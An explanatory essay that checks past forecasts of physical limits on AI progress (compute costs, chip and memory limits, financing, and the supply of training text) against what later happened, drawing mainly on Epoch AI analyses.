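# How Well Have Physical-Bottleneck Arguments Against Rapid AI Progress Held Up?

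## What is a physical-bottleneck argument, and how can one be checked?

Developers train modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, by processing enormous amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. Training takes weeks or months, in data centers that draw as much electricity as a town. Each new generation of models has usually used far more computing power than the one before. A physical-bottleneck argument is the claim that this growth will soon reach a material limit, and that AI progress will slow when it does. Since about 2018, analysts have proposed several such limits: the cost of computing, the stock of written text, the speed of generating new data, chip factories, electricity and the construction of data centers. Some of the dates they gave have now passed, so those predictions can be checked.

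### What AI progress consumes

The central input is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI models. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A training run processes data to adjust a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The size of the run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Researchers write these large totals in shorthand, where 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

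Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, shows how a model's size, training data, chips and power use are related. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 3.8e25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists the same figure. Calculating from the hardware gives about the same total. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each can perform about 1e15 FLOP a second, so the cluster would have done 1e26 at full speed. Real clusters spend much of their time moving data, and Meta's ran at about 40% of its peak. Epoch AI estimates that the whole installation needed 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts per chip including cooling and supporting equipment.

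A larger run therefore takes more chips, faster chips or more time. More chips need more electricity and larger buildings, and a larger model needs more training data. Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one H100. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, over ninety times the size of Meta's Llama cluster.

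Time is also an input. A data center that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes roughly two years to build. Training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to extend them beyond about nine months. During a very long run, better chips and methods become available, but the developer cannot use them in that run.

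The final training run also uses only part of an AI company's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and about half for serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to know it has the algorithm right before it commits to a long and costly run.

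Many people expect a limit because training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the compute in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while, because a single leading run in 2025 occupied only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity, but not indefinitely.

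### Why larger runs have gone with better models

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of data. The loss measures its errors. Researchers have found formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate the loss to compute, dataset size and model size, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the three primary factors. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss as a measure of how well a model compresses information in text and says developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

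How compute relates to useful ability matters more than how it relates to text prediction. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Epoch AI found that above that level, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with accuracy about 12 percentage points higher.

Training compute is only loosely related to capability across models from different developers. It accounts for a little under half of the variation in GPQA scores, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives some of the reasons: models with similar training compute differ in the data their developers selected and in the training that followed pretraining. The relation is much tighter when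 a single developer scales up the same recipe. The evidence therefore supports the claim that more compute gives a better model, other things equal, but it doesn't support inferring a model's ability from its FLOP count.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it based on how well each attempt scored.

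### The argument in premises

Whatever the input, call it X, bottleneck arguments share one form:

1. AI progress needs X.
2. The supply of X cannot grow fast enough.
3. Nothing else can replace X.
4. So AI progress will slow by date T.

People rarely dispute that AI progress has needed chips, data and power, but they do disagree about supply, often by a factor of two or three. A difference of that size matters less than it seems when demand grows exponentially. For example, training datasets have recently grown about 2.7 times a year. At that rate, if the world holds 2.7 times as much usable text as a forecaster thought, the text lasts one more year.

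Most of the serious disagreement is about whether anything can replace X. The history of scaling is good evidence that developers have used a great deal of X, but much weaker evidence that they need to, because for most of that period X was cheap enough that they had little reason to look for an alternative. When chips or text run short, their price rises, and companies with billions of dollars at stake start paying researchers to find ways to do without them. The premise that nothing can replace X is therefore tested hardest when the premise about supply comes true. A replacement may not exist, but a forecaster who has shown only that X will be scarce still has to show that nothing can replace it.

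The argument's conclusion also needs checking, because "slow" can mean several things. *AI in 2030* separates the claims people make when they say scaling is "hitting a wall". One is that the scaling laws break down, for which Epoch AI saw scarce public evidence. Another is that the laws hold but models improve less on useful tasks than expected. A third is that each further step is harder to pay for and supply. Epoch AI found this last claim compelling but still expected the scaling trend to continue to 2030.

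### Stocks, rates and ways round

A village bakery illustrates the different kinds of limit. Over a long holiday, when no mill delivers, the flour in the storeroom is a stock limit, meaning a limit on a total amount, and every loaf uses up some of it. The oven is a rate limit because it doesn't run out but can bake only forty loaves an hour. If customers want sixty loaves an hour, the oven is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace at that moment, and a second baker would help little. If the baker then meets demand by making flatbreads on a griddle, that is a bypass, because output grows through another method while the oven's capacity stays the same.

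All the public text in the world is a stock limit for AI, and the number of chips that factories can make in a year is a rate limit. A rate limit does not end growth, since even a constant yearly output of chips adds to the number in use. Builders can also raise a rate limit, given enough lead time, which is the time from the decision to build something to its first use. A forecast of scarce capacity can therefore be right about next year and wrong about the year after. Relieving one binding constraint also usually exposes another, as a bakery that adds a second oven may then run short of flour.

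### The fullest forecast so far

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) is the most complete attempt to quantify these limits. It projected four possible constraints to 2030 (electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and the delays inherent in very large computations) and calculated the largest training run each would allow. It assumed that a single developer could secure 10% to 40% of the power and chips for AI and that a run would last two to nine months.

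Overall, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The existing trend led to about the same figure, since the largest runs in 2024 used around 5e25 FLOP and six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by 4,096. Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint to limit growth and chip manufacturing the second. Data was the most uncertain of the four constraints, and computational delays were further off.

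So the best-known catalogue of AI's physical limits was a forecast that the trend could continue for the rest of the decade. It addressed only feasibility, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a training run would take. The estimate is cautious because it assumed no expansion of the power supply beyond what utilities and independent analysts already projected, and because it excluded synthetic data, which is training data produced by AI models.

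Progress towards 2e29 FLOP is hard to follow from outside because there is little public data on the leading companies' closed models after early 2025. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Fourfold yearly growth from the 2024 level would have given 2e26 by then, so the largest known run was ahead of that pace, and a larger one may well have gone unreported. *AI in 2030*, published a year after the first forecast, came to much the same view and found no single compelling reason for progress to stop before 2030. A leading developer paid for the report, so this finding deserves some extra scrutiny.

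### Four questions and four verdicts

A bottleneck argument can be checked by asking, in order, what its author predicted and by when, whether the input became scarce, whether progress slowed, and if not, why not.

Answering the second question requires evidence of shortage, such as rising prices, queues or rationing. Output figures are not enough, because the supply of an input can grow very fast and still fall short of demand.

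The third is harder than it looks, because no measure of AI ability has even units the way degrees Celsius do, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. A ten-point gain on a test may be a small step at one level and a large one at another, so whether progress has slowed can depend on the measure. A partial remedy is to compare growth before and after a shortage on one measure, then repeat the comparison on a second. Epoch AI did this for 2024. The best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began to climb about 90% faster in April. The length of task that a model can complete, measured separately by the evaluation group METR, began to grow 40% faster in October. Because the two measures have different flaws, their agreement is decent evidence that progress did not slow in that period.

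The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Did the input become scarce? | Did progress slow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held | Yes, by about the stated date | Yes, and the shortage explains it |
| Partly held | Yes | Somewhat: for a time, for some developers, or less than forecast |
| Bypassed | Yes | No, because another input or method took its place |
| Not yet tested | No, or the date is still ahead | Nothing to judge so far |

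If a forecast's date passes without the predicted shortage, the forecast was wrong about supply, but its claim about how a shortage would affect progress remains untested. That claim belongs in the last row, with the missed date noted. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 is in that row because 2030 has not come yet.

A bottleneck judged "bypassed" may still have slowed progress. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, beat the earlier GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although its final training run was very likely smaller. New methods of post-training, the stages after pretraining, could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. This counts as a bypass, but Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because it lacked the time and experimental compute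 to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. With more chips, OpenAI might have had a better model that summer, or the same one sooner. Because we can't observe what would have happened, continued progress shows that a limit did not stop AI but not how much the limit slowed it.

The other common mistake is to judge the headline instead of the forecast. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* covered an Epoch AI paper which projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought the industry could probably find the chips and the money, but that power would be difficult because no existing industrial site uses that much. The paper suggested that companies might spread training across several sites. If developers do that in 2030, someone who remembers only the headline will wrongly count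 the prediction as a failure.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is also easy to misread as a prediction that AI will stall. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, will run out of room to do so within a few years. Their compute growth would then have to slow unless the industry invested at a pace that only an economic transformation could support. This bottleneck argument concerns only the compute of a few companies. Epoch AI writes that "there's no reason to expect a progress “wall” in 2029", because the stock of chips would keep growing and researchers would keep finding better ways to use it.

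## Did rising costs or the end of Moore's law stop compute from growing?

The first bottleneck arguments of the deep-learning era were about money. Analysts made them in response to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the compute used for the best-known AI results since 2012 and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase.

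Better chips explained only part of the growth. Most of it came from researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it could last several more years because the hardware for the largest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware.

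### Who could afford the trend

Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) estimated how long anyone could keep paying for this growth. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The compute used in the largest experiment was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

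Carey set the ceiling at 1% of US GDP, about $200 billion, which is roughly the share that the Manhattan Project reached. At those rates, the 20,000-fold increase from $10 million to $200 billion takes five to six years, which put the end of the trend in 2023 or 2024. A technology company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit about a year sooner. If new hardware made compute 1,000 times cheaper than expected, the trend would last only three to four years longer. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that the trend would continue for five years on proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction, since by these figures private companies would have fallen behind before the five years were up.

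### What a better model should cost

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) relates compute to performance rather than to time. Its theoretical argument is that deep networks tend to have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters must grow with the data. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the amount of data. Statistical theory also implies that error falls, at best, with the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute. In general, compute should grow at least with the fourth power of performance.

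Thompson and colleagues analyzed 1,058 papers and found that compute on ImageNet, a test in which a program labels photographs, had grown with about the ninth power of performance, faster than theory suggested. At that rate, halving the error takes 512 times the compute. They projected that cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost $10^20, around a million times the world's yearly economic output.

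The $100 billion projection is very uncertain because it depends on how fast compute is assumed to grow as error falls. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement. If compute grows with the ninth power of the improvement, this takes about 1,800 times the compute, or roughly $2 billion from a starting cost of $1 million. The published projection is a 100,000-fold increase, which matches the steeper relation, about the fourteenth power, that the same paper found when it estimated compute from the hardware used. A different curve, which fitted the data about equally well, gives $10^19 for the same target.

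Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They forecast that either methods would become far more efficient or performance would stagnate. In a 2021 magazine article, excerpted by Mind Matters (2021), they added a date to their projection. If past gains continued, the best systems would reach 5% error by 2025, and getting there would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. The ImageNet projection was never properly tested, because developers had by then moved their largest runs from photographs to text. But the general claim, that deep learning would have to become more efficient to keep improving at an affordable price, has held up well. Their own data already showed some of this, since three years of better algorithms were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

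### When one run would cost more than the US economy

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gave the most precise dates.

A doubling every 3.4 months is about 3.5 doublings a year, which multiplies compute by 11.5. Lohn and Musser priced compute at what Google charged to rent its AI chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.64e19 FLOP). By the end of 2021 the trend implied a run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million. If prices stay constant and US GDP grows 3% a year from its 2019 level, as they assumed, the cost then rises like this:

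| End of year | Cost of the largest run on the 3.4-month trend | Share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $450 million | 0.002% |
| 2022 | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| 2023 | $60 billion | 0.2% |
| 2024 | $700 billion | 3% |
| 2025 | $8 trillion | 30% |
| 2026 | $90 trillion | over 300% |

Lohn and Musser projected that, if the trend continued, a single training run would cost more than US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, which was faster than the recent record, the date would move only to May 2027, because costs on this trend rise tenfold in about 11 months. For the same reason, a tenfold error in the starting price would move the date by less than a year.

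They concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years and might already have broken. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days of compute, when the trend implied 20,000. They also thought that chips would run short, and that coordinating thousands of them was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model, with 530 billion parameters, was so big that each copy took up 280 chips, which had to keep passing results to one another. Some experts doubted that developers could spread such models over many more chips.

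Lohn and Musser expected AI progress to continue but to depend more on better algorithms and on systems built for particular problems. They advised governments to invest in researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* again described slower growth in the largest runs and added that demand for the largest models seemed to be weakening.

### Transistors and memory

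In June 2023, Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* gave two independent reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking by about 2030. The first is that a transistor is a switch, and once it is small enough, the random motion of heat can flip it. One estimate put that limit at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres. The second is that chipmakers print circuits with light and cannot print details much finer than its wavelength. The chair of the industry's planning body expected the printing method to reach its limit around 2029.

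Constantin's tightest limit on compute growth came from memory. Over twenty years the peak speed of processors had risen 90,000-fold, but the rate at which ordinary memory chips could supply them with data had risen only 30-fold. Moving data already took about two and a half months of a six-month training run. If developers let that time no more than double, compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Constantin wrote that GPT-5 would then arrive in 2040. The essay presented this as one of several scenarios and named techniques that might loosen the limit.

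The memory scenario failed quickly. Grok 4's 2025 training run was about 25 times the size of GPT-4's, already above the scenario's bound for 2040. The bound was too low because it treated memory as one slowly improving supply shared by a whole cluster, whereas each added chip brings its own. Communication between chips remains a problem, but developers have handled it well enough for Meta to train Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips at once. The predicted end of transistor shrinking is still a few years off, so that prediction remains untested.

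In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, written after GPT-4's release, Chau similarly argued that most of the hardware gains in machine learning had come from specialised chips and hand-written instructions for them. Chau held that engineers can make such gains only once, and that growth then has to come from buying more hardware. Chau cited an industry estimate that a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train and one with ten trillion about $30 billion. Based on this and two further essays on algorithms and data, Chau concluded that AI progress was slowing or close to slowing, and that the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 was under 5%. It is too early to judge the second claim. The first was wrong, at least for the next two years, since the best scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index began to rise faster in April 2024.

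### What happened to the growth rate

The 3.4-month doubling ended before most of these forecasts appeared. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, compute for the largest run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Epoch AI, in a 2024 analysis of models that ranked among the ten largest at their release, dated the slowdown to around 2018. Since then, compute for the largest runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, doubling roughly every six months. Across several ways of measuring the trend, Epoch AI put growth at four to five times a year.

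That rate has been fairly steady. GPT-3 used 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, and fourfold annual growth from there gives 1e25 by March 2023 and 4e25 by December 2023. GPT-4, released that March, used an estimated 2e25, and Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, used an estimated 5e25. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-4 would have used about eighty times as much as it did.

The forecasters were right that growth of 11.5 times a year could not last, though they did not predict a halt. They were less right about the cause, because the trend broke when the largest runs still cost a few million dollars, nowhere near 1% of GDP. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers could scale up quickly before 2018 because their experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, but runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters that had to be built first.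 The old trend was also inflated by AlphaGo Zero and a related system, which used most of their compute to play practice games against themselves. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

At the slower rate, training runs would still become unaffordable, but later. Lohn and Musser estimated that GPT-3 cost $1.65 million at rental prices. If compute quadrupled each year and prices stayed constant, a run would cost about $7 billion in mid-2026, or 0.03% of GDP, and would pass 1% of GDP around the start of 2029. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would pass 1% around the end of 2031.

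### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI has split the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 into three factors. The factors multiply, so each one's share of that growth is calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More chips per run | 1.69-fold | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | about 27% |

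Together these give 3.6-fold growth, a little below the measured total of about 4.2-fold, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Clusters may also have used their chips slightly more fully over time, but only 22 models had usable figures on this.

Developers pay for both of the first two factors, which together increased the chip-hours in a run about 2.6-fold a year. Roughly three quarters of the growth in compute therefore came from buying more computing time and one quarter from better chips. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. Even if chips had stopped improving in 2018, the same growth in chip-hours would have made runs about 2.6 times larger each year, though progress would have been slower and more expensive.

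Chips became faster partly through smaller transistors and partly by using shorter numbers. A standard operation uses 32-bit numbers, but neural networks tolerate less precision, and GPT-3 used 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory and are faster to compute with. Lohn and Musser found that the price of a full-precision operation had not fallen since 2017, but that Nvidia's newest chips trained models two to three times faster than its 2017 chips because they used shorter numbers. OpenAI's count treated every operation alike, so it recorded this change as a faster chip. Epoch AI's split does not list it separately. Lohn and Musser thought the technique was close to its practical limit, since a model's quality suffers once its numbers become too coarse.

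Run length will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Without longer runs, the other two factors would increase compute about 2.4-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference only by adding chips faster, which means spending more.

### Whether money limits growth in 2026

Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is more than the share Carey thought a government might devote to a single experiment, though this spending is spread across many companies and projects. Analysts have repeatedly raised their forecasts. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion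 in July.

Capital spending by the largest data center builders is outgrowing the income that used to pay for it. Epoch AI added up the accounts of the five largest, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and found that their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends held, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow and Amazon's was doing so, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%.

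Crossing that line does not force a company to stop building, because it can borrow or sell shares. All five companies were still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life. FactSet (2026) described all five as turning to debt, new shares and large leases, and The Decoder reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion in equity. But borrowing, unlike spending from income, requires lenders who expect to get their money back.

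Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute, judging by Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), a study of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion and announced plans to invest $50 billion in data centers. By summer 2026, investors had committed nearly that much in debt. About $34.5 billion of it was for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Another $15.2 billion was for five data centers, under a similar arrangement. Much of the lending came before Anthropic's annualised revenue rose to over $47 billion by May 2026, so it is a fair test of whether investors will lend against future growth. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely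 to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

The Information reached the opposite view, that capital, not compute, was becoming the main bottleneck. It cited an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and introduced a discussion among executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. Both views can be right, because borrowers differ. The terms of Anthropic's debt show how much a guarantor matters. Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the deployment, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors who lent the remaining $4.5 billion wanted 8.5%, because they had no guarantee and would be repaid last.

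Google supports the data-center loans in a similar way, and its parent, Alphabet, is one of the five companies whose spending is outpacing their cash. The study also covers only one borrower, whose revenue is growing exceptionally fast, and only runs to August 2026. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, which arranged the chip financing, describe it as the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for leading AI developers through 2028. At Huang's price, 20 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion, twenty times what Anthropic's lenders had provided.

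## Did AI developers run out of training text?

The stock of public text written by people is limited, and developers can't buy more of it as they can try to do with chips. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), Epoch AI's first measurement of this stock, found that it was growing about 7% a year, while the largest training datasets were growing by more than 50%. If both trends continued, developers would eventually use up the text, but it was unclear when.

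### The two forecasts

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that AI developers would probably run out of text of all kinds between 2030 and 2050. They expected the high-quality text that developers preferred, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and carefully chosen web pages, to run out sooner. It came to only about 9 trillion words, and the largest dataset already held 2 trillion. Their median date for using it up was 2024, and they thought it almost certain to be gone before 2027. They warned that AI progress might slow as a result.

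The researchers reached the 9 trillion figure by first estimating that the books, papers and code in digital form came to between about 1.5 and 7 trillion words. They then assumed that such sources would make up 30% to 50% of any good dataset, as they did in the best datasets of the day. On that assumption, the supply of these sources limited the total, however much web text there was.

The 2024 update of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) dropped the recipe. Other researchers had since found that carefully filtered web text alone could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. They had also found that models could benefit from training on the same text several times, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

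The new calculation starts from the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, which holds about 510 trillion tokens. Filtering out poor pages and then accounting for repeated use of the rest in training gives about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Since repetition multiplies the text by two to five, these figures imply that filtering keeps about 12% to 30% of the raw web.

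Training datasets were growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024 would grow to 300 trillion in 3.4 years and 400 trillion in 3.8. Villalobos and colleagues therefore put the median date for full use of public text at 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

### From text to compute

Converting tokens into FLOP makes this forecast comparable with the forecasts for chips and power. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that models trained with a given amount of compute perform best at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With 4e14 tokens, a little above the central estimate, a model trained at this ratio has 4e14 / 20 = 2e13 parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 2e13 × 4e14, or about 5e28 FLOP. The same calculation with 3e14 tokens gives 2.7e28 FLOP.

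In this calculation, model size grows in proportion to dataset size, so compute grows with the square of the dataset. A run with a hundred times the compute needs only ten times the text, and if compute grows fourfold a year, the text needed doubles each year.

The largest runs are still well short of 5e28 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI used nearly 1e27 calculations, about a fiftieth of that, to train GPT-6 Astra. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would use about 58 trillion tokens.

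Developers often depart from that ratio, though, by training a smaller model on more text. This practice, called overtraining, produces a slightly worse model for the same training compute, but one that costs less to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times the standard amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of text would last until 2027 if developers overtrained fivefold, and would be gone by 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold. Tenfold overtraining would raise the text needed for a run of 1e27 FLOP from 58 trillion tokens to about 180 trillion.

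A developer that has run out of text can also keep adding parameters while the dataset stays the same size. By the 2024 estimate, this could match the improvement from up to a hundredfold increase in compute with ample text, after which the gains level off. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would use 2e29 FLOP, only about four times the 5e28 FLOP at which the text would be fully used.

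### "Peak data"

In late 2024 and early 2025, prominent people in AI said that training text had run out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024 that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that compute keeps growing, but "we have but one internet". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he compared data to a fossil fuel that had run out and expected agents and synthetic data to come next. In January 2025, xAI founder Elon Musk said that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this had happened "basically last year" (Fortune, 2025).

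Neither gave a figure for how much text remained. Taken literally, Musk's claim does not fit the disclosed numbers, since Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens were about 3% of the indexed web. It fits better if only the best text counts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset that keeps about 1% of the web archive Common Crawl. That leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3. The Decoder suggested that Sutskever was concerned with the knowledge in the text, because copying a file adds no new insights.

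These claims came at a time of disappointment with larger pretraining runs. In November 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large model that GPT-5 soon overtook. This evidence is ambiguous because a developer short of good text would see weaker gains from larger runs, but one with plenty might also stop scaling up pretraining once post-training offered a cheaper way to improve its models.

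A year later, in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, wrote that the step from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any his team had seen, with "No walls in sight!" *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an Nvidia researcher, sets this remark beside Sutskever's. Vinyals was promoting his own company's model and gave no dataset size, so his remark is weak evidence about whether text was running out, but it is some evidence against a general plateau in pretraining.

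The sceptical online essay *The Data Wall is Important* argues that companies competing for investors would project confidence whether or not they had solved the shortage, and that the public had only rumours that any of them had. That is still largely true for closed models, but developers of open models have published a good deal about how they get more use out of their text.

### Reading the same text again

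The simplest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to train on it more than once. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on different mixtures of fresh and repeated text. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained on 178 billion tokens with no repetition.

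They fitted a formula for the effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. By this formula, four passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much different text, and sixteen passes are equivalent to one pass over about 10.5 times as much. The equivalent amount never exceeds about 16 times the original, however many passes are made.

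*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that the returns from repetition fade sooner. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But repeated text fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300. Repetition could also do harm, which is impossible under the earlier formula. In about a quarter of the cases that could be compared, a model trained on its text repeatedly ended up worse than one trained on it once.

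For a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Larger models might therefore gain even less from repetition, although the best number of passes barely changed when the text grew along with the model. Tramel adds that leading developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and that practitioners see these models' performance drop after about two passes. Practice varies, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two small models that each made four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. The 2024 forecast's multiplier of two to five still looks reasonable, though perhaps a little high for the largest models.

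### Filtering, images and private text

Better filtering lets models learn more from each token. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. Later datasets drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to pick out useful pages.

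Filtering also throws away text that larger models can learn from, Mohri and colleagues found. They took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each for as long as their budget allowed. Small models did better on the filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw sample once they had trained long enough. Large models even improved when the researchers added documents with the words shuffled into random order, presumably because related words still appeared together.

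If this holds at full scale, the usable stock of text grows with compute, and the low-quality text that Villalobos and colleagues counted separately in 2022 becomes useful. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl could beat training on a filtered version at about 1e30 FLOP. That is a long extrapolation, because 1e30 FLOP is about a thousand times GPT-6 Astra's training compute and their largest experimental sample held 10 billion tokens.

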